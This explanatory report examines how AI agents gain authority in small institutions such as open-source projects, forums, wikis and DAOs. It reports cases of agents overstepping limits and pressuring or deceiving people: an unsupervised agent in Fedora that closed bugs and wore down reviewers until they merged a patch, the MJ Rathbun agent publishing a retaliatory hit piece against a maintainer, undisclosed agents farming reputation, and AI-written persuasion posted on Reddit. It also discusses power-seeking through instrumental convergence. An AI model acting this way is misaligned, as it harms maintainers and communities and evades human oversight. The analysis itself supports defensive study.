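# AI agents acquiring positions of authority in small human institutions

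## How small institutions hand out authority, and when an agent can be said to acquire it

An AI agent is an AI system that takes actions over many steps, such as posting, submitting code or voting, without a person approving each one. Its operator is the person or organisation that sets it up and runs it. Agents now take part in open-source software projects, online forums, wikis and decentralized autonomous organizations (DAOs), which hold funds and make decisions through votes on a blockchain. These institutions give some members positions of authority, which are roles that let the holder decide for others, for example by approving code, removing posts, banning members, casting other people's votes or spending shared money. The members who hand out these roles often know a candidate only through visible work, votes or tokens, all of which an agent can produce or hold.

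The Apache Software Foundation, a non-profit that hosts open-source projects, lets each project turn regular contributors into "committers". According to the foundation's *Guide for new project committers*, a committer can write to the project's source code directly, while other contributors submit each change for review. The project's management committee chooses committers for its own reasons, so someone can follow all the advice in the foundation's *Becoming a committer* for years and never get the role.

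In 2024, token holders in the DAO that governs Arbitrum, a network built on the Ethereum blockchain, voted to lend a block of votes to Event Horizon, a team that ran a voting pool for small holders. Arbitrum DAO's *Delegate to Voter Enfranchisement Pool* (2024) gave the pool the votes of 7,000,000 ARB, Arbitrum's token, for one year. The team expected this to make it about the fifteenth largest delegate, meaning a person or program that votes with tokens belonging to others. The DAO kept the tokens and could recall the votes, and three members of a five-person committee could turn any of the pool's decisions into an abstention. An Apache committer, by contrast, receives a standing permission that rests on colleagues' trust.

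### The institutions and their roles

An open-source project publishes its source code and invites anyone to propose changes, called pull requests. Somebody with the right to merge a pull request must accept it before it becomes part of the software. Larger projects split this right into steps. In the documentation team of Kubernetes, a widely used system for running software across many machines, members may comment on pull requests, reviewers give feedback that the author has to address, and approvers merge. Kubernetes' *Roles and responsibilities* requires two sign-offs for each change, one on technical accuracy and one for approval, but an approver can give both, so one person's judgement can be enough to change the public site.

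On a moderated forum, authority means control over what other people see. Discourse, a common forum program, sorts users into trust levels from 0 to 4. According to *Is there a Trust Level Permissions Table?*, a thread on Discourse's support forum, users at level 3 can rename and move other people's topics, and a spam flag from one of them immediately hides a brand-new user's post. Users at level 4 can also edit any post and close topics. Moderators and administrators rank above every trust level.

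Administrators on the English Wikipedia can delete pages, lock them against editing, block users, and grant or remove most other access rights, according to Wikipedia's user access levels page. They have no more say over article content than other editors do. By convention, though, they also judge the outcome of certain discussions, such as whether to delete a page, which is a kind of decision right.

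*Slaying the Dragon* (Balietti, Saggese and colleagues, 2025) describes a DAO as a set of smart contracts, which are programs that run on a blockchain, together with the people who hold its governance tokens. These tokens can be traded, and each usually carries one vote. Holders can vote directly or delegate their votes to another address while keeping the tokens. Delegates may own few tokens themselves. Their influence often comes from the combined votes that others delegate to them (*Fairness in Token Delegation*, 2025). Once a proposal has won a majority and met the quorum, which is the minimum participation for a vote to count, it executes on the blockchain after a fixed delay. Many DAOs also vote off-chain, on platforms such as Snapshot. This is cheaper, but the DAO might not honour the result.

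Turnout is only about 5% of circulating tokens, according to *Concave is the New Linear* (2026), so a large delegate has more power than its share of all tokens would suggest. *Systematizing DAO Governance* (Madhwal, Lebedev and colleagues, 2026) covers 54 DAOs, with delegate records for 52. The largest delegate controlled a median of about 42% of the delegated votes, and the ten largest together about 98%. In roughly two thirds of the DAOs where the calculation was possible, the largest delegate could meet the quorum alone.

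To pass, a proposal needs a quorum and a majority, sometimes a supermajority. When turnout is low, the votes needed for a quorum come closer to being a majority. For example, a hypothetical DAO might have 100 million tokens, a quorum of 3 million and a usual turnout of 5 million. A delegate with slightly more than 3 million votes, about 3% of all tokens, could meet the quorum alone and outvote everyone else who usually votes.

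### How authority passes to a new holder

In the simplest route, software counts what an account has done and promotes it automatically when it reaches a threshold. By default, Discourse grants level 1 to an account that has opened 5 topics, read 30 posts and spent 10 minutes reading. Level 2 requires, among other things, an hour of reading spread over 15 days, replies in three different topics and one like from another user. For level 3, the account must have read posts on half of the last 100 days and received at least 20 likes, from five or more users on seven or more days. Wikipedia grants "extended confirmed" status, which lets an account edit pages closed to newcomers, after 30 days and 500 edits.

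The signal here is sustained activity, which used to take a person many evenings. An agent can do the reading and clicking with almost no effort. It still has to sit through waiting periods, but an operator can wait with fifty accounts as easily as with one. Institutions knew about reputation farming (activity meant to build a trusted record rather than to do the work itself) well before agents arrived. Discourse ignores likes in personal messages and requires likes from several users, so that two friends can't meet the requirement by trading them. Wikipedia can withdraw extended confirmed status from someone who piles up trivial edits. The requirement for likes from five users is harder for an agent to meet alone, unless its operator also controls those five users. That would be a Sybil attack, in which one actor poses as many members.

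When existing holders of authority appoint others, human judgement replaces the counter. A Kubernetes documentation contributor needs at least five substantial pull requests and two sponsors just to become a member. For reviewers of Kubeflow, a set of machine-learning tools, the project's *Community Membership* lists stricter requirements: at least three months of consistent contributions, 15 substantial pull requests reviewed or merged, a sponsor, and no objection from the other approvers. On Discourse, too, only staff can grant level 4. Appointers rely on the quality of the work and their impression of the person. Apache suggests that candidates set aside time every week, and preferably every day, to follow the project's mailing list, besides writing code, answering users' questions and testing releases.

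Agents make code and answers easier to produce but no easier for the sponsor to read, so the burden shifts from the candidate to the gatekeeper, the person whose approval a newcomer needs. The usual deterrent also weakens. The Apache Software Foundation warns that ticking boxes to game the system will reflect badly on the candidate and probably on the candidate's employer, but that only deters someone with a reputation to lose.

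In an election the wider membership decides. The English Wikipedia now holds one for administrators about every five months, alongside its older procedure of open discussion. Under the May 2026 rules on Wikipedia's administrator elections page, candidates take questions for five days, editors vote in secret for seven, and a candidate needs 70% support and at least 20 votes in favour to win. Across the three elections from October 2024 to December 2025, 26 of 60 candidates won. Voters judge candidates by their editing history and their answers to questions, so a human candidate usually needs a long record of unpaid work and has to accept some discomfort in public. Bots may not vote, and trusted editors check the ballots for people voting twice, but the only formal prerequisite the page lists for candidates is an extended confirmed account. Wikipedia has also been short of candidates. Requests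 under the older procedure fell from 920 in 2007 to 36 in 2016 and then averaged about 23 a year, so it has some reason to welcome a newcomer that doesn't tire.

In delegation, unlike in an election, each supporter lends a specific number of votes and can normally take them back. Token holders look at a delegate's profile, stated views and voting record. Reading every proposal and explaining every vote takes a conscientious human delegate the most effort, and most holders delegate precisely to avoid that work. An agent can do both around the clock, but it may still vote badly. A long list of tidy explanations is weaker evidence of good voting than it was when each one took somebody an afternoon.

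Buying authority requires no reputation. Whoever buys governance tokens gets the votes, and the signal is money at risk. The proposal for the Arbitrum loan valued 200,000 ARB at roughly $100,000. At that rate, buying 7,000,000 ARB would have cost about $3.5 million, and probably more because such a large order would have pushed the price up. AI does not lower this cost, so money is the only signal on the list that works equally well against agents and people. An older weakness is that an attacker can also borrow tokens for the length of a vote.

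The last way to acquire authority is by default, when nobody else is active. The Arch User Repository is a community collection of software packages for the Arch Linux operating system. According to iTnews' *Arch Linux halts package adoptions after malware hijacking wave*, any registered user can adopt a package there once its maintainer has abandoned it, and gets full rights to change it. Attackers used this route to compromise more than 1,500 packages in June 2026. The chat platform Discord has a stricter rule. If the owner of a server with 100 members has been away for at least a month, ownership can pass to someone who is already a moderator or administrator there. In both cases the signal for handing over authority is the absence of a rival, and on Arch, meeting that condition took almost no effort even before agents. The new holder also inherits trust that somebody else earned. The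 Next Web's *Attackers hijacked over 1,500 Arch Linux packages to steal developers' secrets* attributes the structural problem to trust being placed in a package's name and history over its present maintainer, and counts roughly 13,000 abandoned packages still open to adoption.

### When an agent can be said to hold authority

An agent with a busy account is not yet an agent in a position of authority. Five questions sort the cases:

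1. Does the agent hold a real decision right? A Kubernetes member's comment on a pull request binds nobody, while an approver's merge changes the site. If a person has to confirm each of the agent's decisions, the right remains with that person, at least for as long as the person actually checks.
2. Did the other members know that it was an agent? A label on the account counts. A hint that only specialists would catch probably does not.
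3. Did the institution authorise an agent to hold the role? Openness does not settle this. Event Horizon later moved its Arbitrum pool to AI agents, and another delegate, Curia, in *Curia Delegate Communication Thread*, objected that the change was outside the original mandate (what the institution had authorised the role-holder to do) and that the DAO had not ratified it.
4. Who chose the goal, the agent or its operator? An agent may pursue a maintainer's role because its operator told it to, or because it worked out for itself that the role would help with some other task. From outside the two look the same. Telling them apart takes the operator's instructions and the agent's logs, which outsiders rarely have.
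5. Can the institution take the role back? A forum administrator can demote an account in a moment. Signing power on a blockchain is harder to withdraw, because it belongs to whoever has the cryptographic key; Algithami (2026), in *Autonomous Agents on Blockchains*, calls it a bearer asset and contrasts it with a revocable permission.

The answers separate three situations that news reports tend to confuse. An institution may appoint an agent openly, which leaves the questions of how far its mandate reaches and who answers for its mistakes. An agent may instead gain a role while passing as human. It then has the same right to make decisions, but the members' consent is defective because they believed they were choosing a person. An agent may also have influence without any role, for instance when overworked approvers merge whatever its reviews recommend, or when delegates copy its voting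 advice. The members then have no position to revoke and can only stop relying on the agent or block its account.

Who chose the goal matters because of a long-standing worry about power-seeking, an AI system's active effort to gain or keep influence that its designers did not intend. An agent that becomes a moderator on its operator's orders has acquired authority without any power-seeking of its own. The argument for expecting power-seeking, which the computer scientist Steve Omohundro made in 2008 and the philosopher Nick Bostrom named instrumental convergence, is that many different final goals make the same intermediate steps useful. A system built to prove theorems and a system built to make paperclips both do better if they stay switched on, keep their goals and control more resources. For the argument to apply, the system has to plan, have goals that concern results in the world,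 and have enough time to benefit from influence. An agent ordered to get one fix merged by tonight gains nothing from a reviewer's role that takes three months to earn, but one ordered to keep a program in good shape for years might gain a lot. Even then, the attempt has to look worthwhile given the odds of success, the consequences of getting caught, any aversion the agent has to the methods involved, and how well it could do without the role.

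### Why researchers look at small institutions

These institutions leave records that companies and governments mostly do not. Code repositories and wikis keep a public history of who changed what and who approved it. Madhwal and colleagues reconstructed DAO proposals, votes and delegated voting power from public data, and they call DAO governance unusually observable. But the records identify only accounts. The researchers could not tell whether two delegate addresses belonged to one person, and a list of votes does not show whether a human or an agent cast them.

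Events are also frequent enough to compare. One study began with 7,864 organisations listed on Tally, a website for DAO voting, and kept 743 after removing test entries, outdated entries, and organisations that had no recorded proposal or whose token was not on a live blockchain. Busy software projects decide on pull requests every day.

Losses are usually recoverable. Editors can restore a vandalised page, and maintainers can reverse a bad merge. Arch's maintainers reset the malicious changes and banned the accounts, though this does not undo any password theft by the malware. DAOs are the main exception. *Concave is the New Linear* estimates that the major DAOs' treasuries exceed $8 billion in total. Algithami stresses that a completed blockchain transaction is final, so a DAO that removes a bad delegate still cannot reverse a payment that has already gone out.

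## Earning or forcing the right to change code in open-source projects

Most open-source contributors change a project many times under supervision before anyone lets them change it alone. The first contribution is usually small, such as a documentation correction or a fix for a bug someone else has already described. Merging it gives the contributor no rights, but the maintainer has learned that the change worked and that the contributor answers questions sensibly, and will probably read the next one a little faster.

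Next, contributors become familiar with the code and the people. According to the *Contributing guide* for Matplotlib, a popular Python library for drawing charts, previous experience with the library helps a contributor understand why it works the way it does. People who stay take on more of the routine work, and eventually a maintainer may offer them commit access, which Apache committers also have. A project with a single maintainer seldom has a list of requirements like those of Kubernetes or Kubeflow, so the offer depends on what the maintainer thinks of the candidate and how badly the maintainer needs help.

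### The xz backdoor

Xz is a set of file compression tools included in many Linux systems. Lasse Collin was maintaining it without pay when an account named Jia Tan sent in a first patch on 29 October 2021, according to the programmer Russ Cox's *Timeline of the xz open source attack* (2024). The patch added a settings file for text editors, and another a month later fixed an apparent problem with building the software. Cox sees nothing wrong with these early patches even in hindsight. Collin first merged a change from Jia Tan in February 2022 and had accepted four by late April.

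On 22 April someone signing as Jigar Kumar complained on the xz mailing list that one of Jia Tan's patches had not been merged. A month later someone using the name Dennis Ens asked whether anyone still maintained the Java version. Collin apologised for his slowness and wrote that Jia Tan, who had been helping him outside the mailing list, might have a bigger role in future. In June Kumar wrote that nothing would progress until the project had a new maintainer. Collin answered that he had not lost interest, but that long-term mental health issues had limited what he could do. He added that xz was "an unpaid hobby project". Ens offered sympathy and suggested that he pass on part of the work. By 29 June Collin was describing Jia Tan as "practically a co-maintainer already".

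The journalist Brian Krebs later observed that many of these email addresses appeared nowhere else on the internet, even in leaked data. Cox thinks somebody probably created them to push Collin into giving Jia Tan more control. If so, this was a Sybil attack in which a handful of fake members only had to wear down one overworked person, not swing a vote.

Collin handed the project over in stages. Jia Tan joined its GitHub organisation in October 2022, began to receive its bug reports in November, and was merging changes directly by 30 December. In March 2023 Jia Tan published a release for the first time. Jia Tan also had Google's automated bug-hunting service send its findings on xz to Jia Tan, and in January 2024 moved the project's website to pages that Jia Tan controlled. On 23 February 2024 Jia Tan added the backdoor, hidden in binary test files that nobody was likely to read closely.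 On Debian, Ubuntu, Fedora and some other Linux systems, the backdoor let its owner run any command on a machine without logging in. The developer Andres Freund discovered it and warned the public on 29 March, by which time it had reached a beta version of Fedora and Debian's testing branch.

Jia Tan took at most 14 months to get commit access, then spent about as long using it to prepare for the backdoor before adding it. The whole attack took two years or more, which is the figure people usually give.

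### Kai Gritun and reputation farming

In February 2026 an agent made a much faster start on the same path. Somebody created a GitHub account named Kai Gritun on the first of the month, and within two weeks it had opened 103 pull requests in 95 repositories, according to Socket, which sells security products to software developers. Maintainers merged some of them, including some in major projects. The account's profile did not disclose that an agent was operating it.

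CSO Online's *Open source maintainers being targeted by AI agent* (2026) describes an email to Nolan Lawson, who maintains a JavaScript database called PouchDB and works for Socket. The sender introduced itself as an autonomous AI agent, claimed "6+ merged PRs on OpenClaw", an open-source program for running agents, and asked to contribute to high-impact projects. It was using its earlier merges as a reference, though the maintainers who accepted them had judged a few lines of code and probably didn't mean to vouch for the sender.

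Socket argues that agents able to send this many pull requests could help set up supply chain attacks, in which someone tampers with one component to reach everyone who uses it. The company stands to benefit from that conclusion, and one of its employees received the email. The number of pull requests is easier to trust because they are public on GitHub. The account got leads for paid work at most, and no project is known to have made it a maintainer.

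Reputation farming on GitHub predates Kai Gritun. In 2024 the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry body, warned about accounts that commented on or approved issues and pull requests that projects had already closed. This activity did nothing for the software, but it made the accounts look like participants in well-known projects. A maintainer who read the discussions could see that the comments were empty. That check would not have helped with Kai Gritun, whose merged changes were real and wanted by maintainers. A public list of pull requests does not show whether their author mainly wanted a record to point to. A human graduate looking for a first job might send small fixes to dozens of projects for much the same reason, and few people would object.

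### What an agent speeds up

Jia Tan got four changes accepted in a little under six months. Kai Gritun, an AI agent, opened about seven pull requests a day. Comparing accepted work with submitted work favors the agent, but the difference in output is still very large. Kubeflow asks a prospective reviewer for 15 substantial pull requests. At Kai Gritun's rate, an agent could submit 15 in just over two days, though they would have to be substantial and somebody would have to accept them. The agent would also have to wait out the rest of the three months Kubeflow requires and find a sponsor.

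The xz dates show where the time went.

| Step | When Jia Tan reached it | What an agent changes |
|---|---|---|
| First patch | 29 October 2021 | Finds a small job and writes the change in minutes |
| First merged change | 7 February 2022, after 3 months | Little: a maintainer still has to read it |
| "Practically a co-maintainer" | 29 June 2022, after 8 months | Helps at any hour, but the maintainer's confidence grows at its own pace |
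| Direct commits | By 30 December 2022, after 14 months | Nothing: the maintainer decides |
| Backdoor added | 23 February 2024, after nearly 28 months | May shorten the technical preparation |

Kai Gritun's 103 pull requests also went to 95 different repositories. Spreading contributions this widely adds well-known names to an account's profile but does little to make the account familiar to any maintainer. Collin came to rely on Jia Tan because the same account kept returning to one neglected project and took on some of his work. An agent could do the same without getting bored, but it would have to keep contributing to one project.

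An AI agent could contribute to many projects at once. Suppose a patient newcomer has a 1% chance of gaining commit access to any given project. Someone who tries 95 projects would have about a 62% chance of succeeding at least once, if the outcomes are independent. The 1% is invented, and the outcomes would not be fully independent, because maintainers warn one another and a public profile shows every attempt. Still, an operator with many agents pays mostly for computing, while a person posing as Jia Tan had to spend evenings on one project for more than a year.

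Language models also make it easier to run supporting personas like Kumar and Ens, who each needed only a few plausibly impatient emails, timed to follow Collin's replies. Those emails exploited the fact that Collin was an exhausted volunteer with no successor. Language models cannot create that situation, but many open-source projects are already in it.

### Fedora: an old account and a tired reviewer

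On 27 May 2026 Adam Williamson, who works on quality assurance for the Linux distribution Fedora, wrote to a contributor about what looked like an unsupervised AI agent working through the contributor's account. He copied in two of the project's mailing lists. The account had been in use since long before AI agents. According to LWN's *AI agent runs amok in Fedora and elsewhere* (2026), it had been active in Bugzilla, Fedora's bug tracker, since at least 2016, though its owner had never been especially busy there.

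Williamson went back through the account's activity for the year. The first odd entry was on 7 April, when the account changed a bug's severity and priority for no apparent reason. On 12 May it began assigning bugs to itself, and it eventually took dozens. As far as Williamson could tell, its owner maintained none of the affected software and could not have fixed the bugs in Fedora. The account closed some reports as soon as it had sent a patch to the outside project that made the software, before any fix had reached Fedora's users. It closed others as not being bugs, in a few cases with a comment that only repeated what the reporter had written. In one report it confidently blamed the firmware and recommended installing a driver, advice Williamson thought was difficult to follow and possibly harmful.

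In the worst episode, a GitHub account connected with the same activity submitted a patch to Anaconda, described as a fix for a bug that made installation fail. The patch actually preserved an option passed to the kernel, the core of the operating system, that seemed unrelated to the bug. When the maintainer objected, the account replied with generated justifications that, in Williamson's words, "eventually overwhelmed the maintainer into merging the fix".

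Martin Kolman, who works on Anaconda, remembered less pressure in the exchange. The team had spent a lot of time reviewing pull requests from what looked like an eager new contributor. After a while the replies became a bit strange, but they stayed plausible, and the account never argued or ignored a question. Both descriptions can be true, because a reviewer with limited time can give way to a contributor who is polite and always has another answer.

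The merge apparently had modest consequences. It's FOSS's *An AI Agent Infiltrated Fedora's Bug Tracker and Wreaked Havoc* reports that the Anaconda team reverted the pull request, but that two related ones had already shipped in version 45.5. The Context (2026) dates that release to 26 May, the day before Williamson's message, and places the reversal in version 45.6, on 2 June. Williamson found nothing in the account's activity that looked outright malicious. He also linked the agent to a second GitHub account, which had sent a pull request to a component that gives a desktop's administration tools their extra privileges. A bad change there could do more damage.

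Who ran the agent remains in dispute. The owner of the Fedora account replied the same day, saying that someone had compromised his credentials and that the agent was not his. A further message gave the address of a GitHub account described as his official one, but Williamson noticed that it was an hour old. The recent emails also differed from the owner's earlier ones in style and technical headers. Williamson set out three possibilities: the owner was telling the truth and had regained control; the owner had been running the agent all along; or an attacker still held the email address and was writing the replies. He did not know which was true and apologised for any offence the second might cause. It's FOSS reports the credential theft as a fact, which is more than the evidence supports. LWN leaves the question open and calls the motive a mystery.

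The agent had little authority. The account's membership of certain Fedora groups let it reassign and close bugs, until another Fedora contributor, Kevin Fenzi, removed it from all of them. The agent never had the right to merge anything into Anaconda. A human maintainer decided to merge, under pressure and on bad information. The account's ten-year record may not have helped much with the merge, since the Anaconda team thought it was dealing with a newcomer.

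Kolman was more worried by the resemblance to xz, where a new contributor had also sent in harmless changes while gaining people's trust. He argued that the early phase of an automated attack could look just like what the team had seen, though he did not claim that this had been an attack.

### Matplotlib: an attack on the gatekeeper

In February 2026 an account belonging to an agent called MJ Rathbun opened a pull request at matplotlib that replaced one way of stacking arrays of numbers with a faster one in three files. By the agent's measurements, the change cut the operation's time by 36%, from 20.63 to 13.18 microseconds. Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer maintainer, closed the request. According to the copy of the agent's reply in Longterm Wiki's *Gatekeeping in Open Source*, he did so because the account's own website identified it as an OpenClaw agent and the project had meant this task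 for human contributors.

The agent responded by publishing an article that named Shambaugh and linking to it from the closed pull request. It had searched his GitHub record and found seven of his own performance improvements that the project had merged, and it accused him of hypocrisy, ego and insecurity. Rathbun's *Two Hours of War* (2026), a log that appeared on the agent's website, lists the steps under the heading "Counterattack" and records the lesson that "research is weaponizable". The log also includes plans to appeal to the other maintainers if the "gatekeeping" went on, and to keep a file of future incidents to support a case for the rights of AI contributors.

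The article did not get the code merged, but it did win the agent some support. In *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, Shambaugh estimated that about a quarter of the online comments he had seen sided with the agent, mostly where people had followed a link to its article without reading the GitHub discussion. The agent later published an apology, but the original article stayed up.

About six days after the attack, the operator came forward anonymously. Shambaugh reports in a later post on his blog, The Shamblog, that the operator described the project as a social experiment to see whether an agent could contribute to scientific software. The operator had told the agent to find bugs in science-related projects, fix them and open pull requests. The agent was also told to schedule its own reminders to check for replies, and to blog frequently so that the operator would not need to read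 its messages. When the agent reported a comment on its work, the operator usually answered "you respond, dont ask me". The operator denied ordering the attack or reading it before publication. After the agent reported the angry reaction, the operator told it only that it "should act more professional". The operator did not explain why the agent kept running for another six days.

The operator also published the agent's "soul" document, a plain text file that sets an OpenClaw agent's personality and that the agent itself may edit. The file contained a description of the agent as a "scientific programming God" and instructions not to stand down if it was right and not to be an asshole. Shambaugh was struck by how tame the file was. It contained no orders to harm anyone and no attempt to trick the underlying model into ignoring its safety training. The operator could not say when the line about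 not standing down was added, so the agent may have written it.

Shambaugh put the odds at 75% that the agent wrote and published the attack without direction, 20% that the operator ordered or approved it, and 5% that a human was pretending to be an agent. As evidence that the agent acted without direction, he cited a continuous 59-hour run of activity that included the pull request, the attack and the apology, and research and writing done too quickly for a person. But the operator is anonymous, the published file might be invented, and outsiders have seen logs only of the actions on GitHub. His figures are one careful person's judgement, and he was the target of the attack. Even if the agent did act without direction, the operator had chosen the goal of getting code into projects, and the agent chose only the method. It was trying to get one change merged, and its log contains no mention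 of a maintainer's role.

### Earned, borrowed and coerced trust

Jia Tan earned a good part of Collin's trust in the ordinary way, through sound early patches and real help. The xz case shows how little such evidence of past work reveals about motive. Kai Gritun earned a weaker kind of trust through merged changes, which formed a record of small, competent jobs for people who had no reason to remember the account.

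A new actor borrows trust when it uses standing that somebody else built up. The agent in Fedora could close bugs because of groups that the account's owner had joined. The permissions worked the same way whether he had lent the agent his standing or a thief had stolen it. Jia Tan also borrowed trust, at a later stage. Linux distributions accepted the poisoned releases because they came from xz, whose reputation Collin had spent more than a decade building. As far as these cases show, agents don't make passwords easier to steal, but they can get more done with a borrowed account, because an agent can work through dozens of bug reports that a human impostor would hardly bother with.

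A coerced gatekeeper gives way because refusing has become unpleasant or tiring, and may think no better of the candidate than before. Kumar and Ens used guilt on Collin, the replies in the Anaconda review were persistent, and MJ Rathbun's article was an attempt to shame Shambaugh publicly. The gatekeeper gave way after the two quieter methods but not after the public attack. Three cases are too few to establish a rule, but a public attack has a drawback for anyone who wants a lasting role, because it warns other maintainers. Shambaugh also had a written policy and colleagues who agreed with him, while Collin was alone.

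In the xz case, the pressure would probably have achieved little by itself. Kumar's complaint that the project needed a new maintainer depended on the availability of a helpful candidate whose patches had already been merged.

### "Judge the code, not the coder"

MJ Rathbun's complaint included the slogan "Judge the code, not the coder," which the programmer Simon Willison (2026) quoted in a blog entry with the same title as Shambaugh's. The argument is serious whatever its source, because anyone can run and measure a piece of code, but nobody can be sure who is behind an account. A change that makes a program faster benefits its users no matter who wrote it, and open-source projects have long accepted work from pseudonymous contributors who never meet.

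Rules about authorship can also put agents that disclose what they are at a disadvantage. MJ Rathbun's website identified it as an agent, and Shambaugh closed its pull request partly for that reason. Kai Gritun's GitHub profile did not disclose that it was an agent, and maintainers merged its work. The projects and tasks were different, so the two cases prove little, but an operator who read about both would conclude that hiding an agent's identity helps get its code merged.

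The Context describes two camps in the debate over the Fedora incident. One wanted to refuse any contribution made with AI help, and to identify human contributors by questioning them until it was clear whether they could defend their patches. The other replied that a rule about AI would not have stopped a patch that seemed to come from a legitimate person, and that what mattered was whether review could catch a bad patch. The Anaconda exchange counts against the first camp's test, at least when the conversation is in writing, because the agent defended a bad patch well enough to get it merged. It is also a problem for the second camp, because the maintainers reviewed the code at length and still accepted it.

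The maintainers' main reply is about labour. Shambaugh explained that Matplotlib requires a human in the loop for new code to limit the burden on the volunteers who review it. The project also prepares small tasks like this one so that beginners can learn from them and perhaps stay. Shambaugh had found the possible speed-up himself, and had spent more time describing it, outlining the solution and measuring the gain than he would have needed to make the change. He wrote that this effort is wasted on "ephemeral AI agents". MJ Rathbun's GitHub account was inactive soon after its operator came forward, so the agent was not going to help with future bugs, even though it had kept notes from one session to the next.

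After more discussion, the maintainers also decided that the change's performance gain was too fragile and too dependent on the particular machine to be worth having. A reader of Shambaugh's blog objected that he should have rejected the code on those grounds and avoided the quarrel. That is a fair point about tactics, but somebody had to do extra work to find out whether the gain was worthwhile. If a project owes every generated patch a full technical answer, whoever generates the most patches controls how its volunteers spend their time.

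The other part of the reply concerns accountability. Shambaugh told the agent on the pull request that whoever had deployed it was responsible for its conduct. The operator was unknown then and has stayed anonymous. When a human contributor's change breaks something, maintainers can ask the author to explain or repair it, and the author has some reason to care about the answer. An agent may not have that reason, though it can give an explanation at once, and the Anaconda team received many such explanations.

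Reading code also has limits even when no AI is involved. In June 2023 an otherwise unknown "Hans Jansen" sent xz a pair of patches that chose a faster checksum routine when the program started. Collin merged the patches and reworked the last of them himself. They gave the backdoor the hook it later used. The change looked like a performance improvement, the same kind of offer that MJ Rathbun made to matplotlib, and Cox acknowledges that it could have been innocent by itself. A reviewer who looked only at the code had no good reason to refuse it.

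The slogan is most persuasive for a single pull request, where there is finished work to judge. Commit access covers changes that nobody has written yet, many of which will go in without a second reader, so whoever grants it has to judge the coder. A project could therefore merge an agent's patch on its merits and still decline to make the agent a committer without contradicting itself. Shambaugh expected the trade-offs behind matplotlib's position to change as AI became more capable and reliable, and asked agents to respect the policy in the meantime.

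## Becoming a moderator or administrator of a forum or wiki

Whoever grants commit access has to judge the coder, but forum and wiki software often grants smaller powers automatically by counting votes, edits or days. Members judge candidates only for the larger roles, and by then a candidate may have a long record that nobody has reviewed as a whole.

### Points, elections and invitations

Stack Exchange is a network of question-and-answer sites, the best known of which is Stack Overflow, for programmers. Users earn reputation points when others vote for their posts, and they gain powers as their points increase. Stack Overflow's *A Theory of Moderation* (2009) calls reputation "a (very) rough measurement" of how far the community trusts someone. Under the 2009 rules, users could flag posts at 15 points, review newcomers' posts at 500, and edit any question or answer on the site at 2,000.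 At 10,000 points, according to Stack Overflow's *New 10k Rep Tools Now Available* (2009), they could also read and restore deleted posts, and vote to delete questions two days after they were closed.

The number of points needed for a privilege varies between sites. According to a list on Meta Stack Exchange, where users discuss the network itself, creating a new topic tag requires 1,500 points on Stack Overflow and 1,000 on the mathematics site. Past the threshold for moderator tools, users get another vote to delete for every further 1,000 points. Stack Overflow (2026) removed one of the lowest thresholds when it opened its public chat rooms to all registered users, who previously needed 20 points.

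An agent could gain most of these privileges by posting many answers, provided they were good enough to attract votes. People cast those votes, but each voter judges one answer and need not know anything else about the account. The software adds up the points and, when an account reaches 10,000, gives it a say in deleting other people's questions without anyone having to decide that it should have one.

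On Stack Exchange, full moderators, who can suspend users, usually have to win a popular vote on their site, though staff may appoint temporary moderators on new sites. To stand on Stack Overflow, a candidate needs 3,000 points and certain badges. The requirement on other sites can be much lower. A user complaining on Meta Stack Exchange wrote that 300 points were enough, so voters could elect someone who had never taken part in the main site. An agent can therefore qualify to stand by posting a lot, but it still has to win the vote. A bad choice could last a long time, because moderators serve for life unless they resign or, in very rare cases, the company removes them.

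The company's product for internal use by businesses has no such election. Users get moderator privileges automatically at 500 points, according to Stack Internal's *Moderator role*. The risk is limited because the role covers only tasks such as editing articles and managing user groups, and an employer normally knows who its staff are.

The English Wikipedia also chooses administrators using both an edit count and the judgement of other editors. An agent could gain extended confirmed status, which would let it stand for administrator, by making enough acceptable edits and waiting a month, as long as no editor blocked it first. It would then have to persuade editors, who can read its past edits and question it.

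In each Reddit community, the existing moderators choose new ones. No amount of karma, Reddit's measure of reputation, makes a user a moderator, and posting a lot can only make an account familiar. Logan MacGregor, a moderator of the debating community r/changemyview, told Community Signal, a podcast for people who run online communities, that the team took him on partly because its queue of reported comments was getting too busy. The community receives tens of thousands of comments a day. An agent offering to help would have to convince several people, since the team normally decides by consensus, but they would need help and know most candidates only through text.

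There is no well-known case of a community making an agent a moderator or administrator without realising it was an agent. This is weak evidence that it has never happened, because a case would become known only if someone discovered the agent. Many communities use automated moderation tools, some built on AI, but their moderators chose the software, know what it is and can switch it off. Agents have also asked for moderator rights on Moltbook, but that is a social network for agents, so they did not need to pass as human.

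### The Zurich accounts on r/changemyview

Between November 2024 and March 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich secretly posted AI-written comments on r/changemyview, which has nearly four million members. People post an opinion there and invite others to argue against it. Posters who change their minds award the commenter a "delta", and members with many deltas have visible evidence that they argue well.

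The researchers' draft, *Can AI Change Your View* (2025), describes how the system worked. It first filtered out posts that required knowledge of events after 2023, then assigned each remaining post at random to one of three methods:

- The generic method gave the language models only the post itself.
- The personalised method added the author's gender, age, ethnicity, location and political orientation, as guessed by another model from the author's last 100 posts and comments.
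- The third method used a model trained on comments that had earned deltas in the past.

The system generated 16 possible replies, and a language model picked one through a knockout tournament. An account posted the winner after a random delay of ten minutes to three hours. A researcher reviewed every comment, so these accounts were not agents in the strict sense. The goal also came entirely from the researchers. 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment* quotes a prompt that falsely told the model that the users had given informed consent.

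The accounts did gain standing, collecting more than 10,000 karma between them. The Decoder's *Researchers used AI to manipulate Reddit users, scrapped study after backlash* reports 1,783 comments and 137 deltas, or about one delta for every 13 comments. The draft reports higher success rates of 18% for personalised comments, 17% for generic ones and 9% for the third method, against about 3% for human commenters. These rates are based on only 478 of the 1,061 posts the accounts had answered, after posts that were no longer online were excluded, which probably explains part of the difference from The Decoder's figures.

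The record looks more modest when divided among individual accounts. *How Far Did They Go* (Jaidka and Ahmed, 2026) mentions 34 accounts and publicly reported totals of 6 to 12 deltas per account. Thirty-four accounts with at least six each would have more than 200 deltas, so that range can describe only some of them, probably the 13 that were still active at the end. After four months, the best of these accounts had a reported 12 deltas, a record like that of a promising regular member. The Zurich draft reserved the word "expert" for users who already had at least 30.

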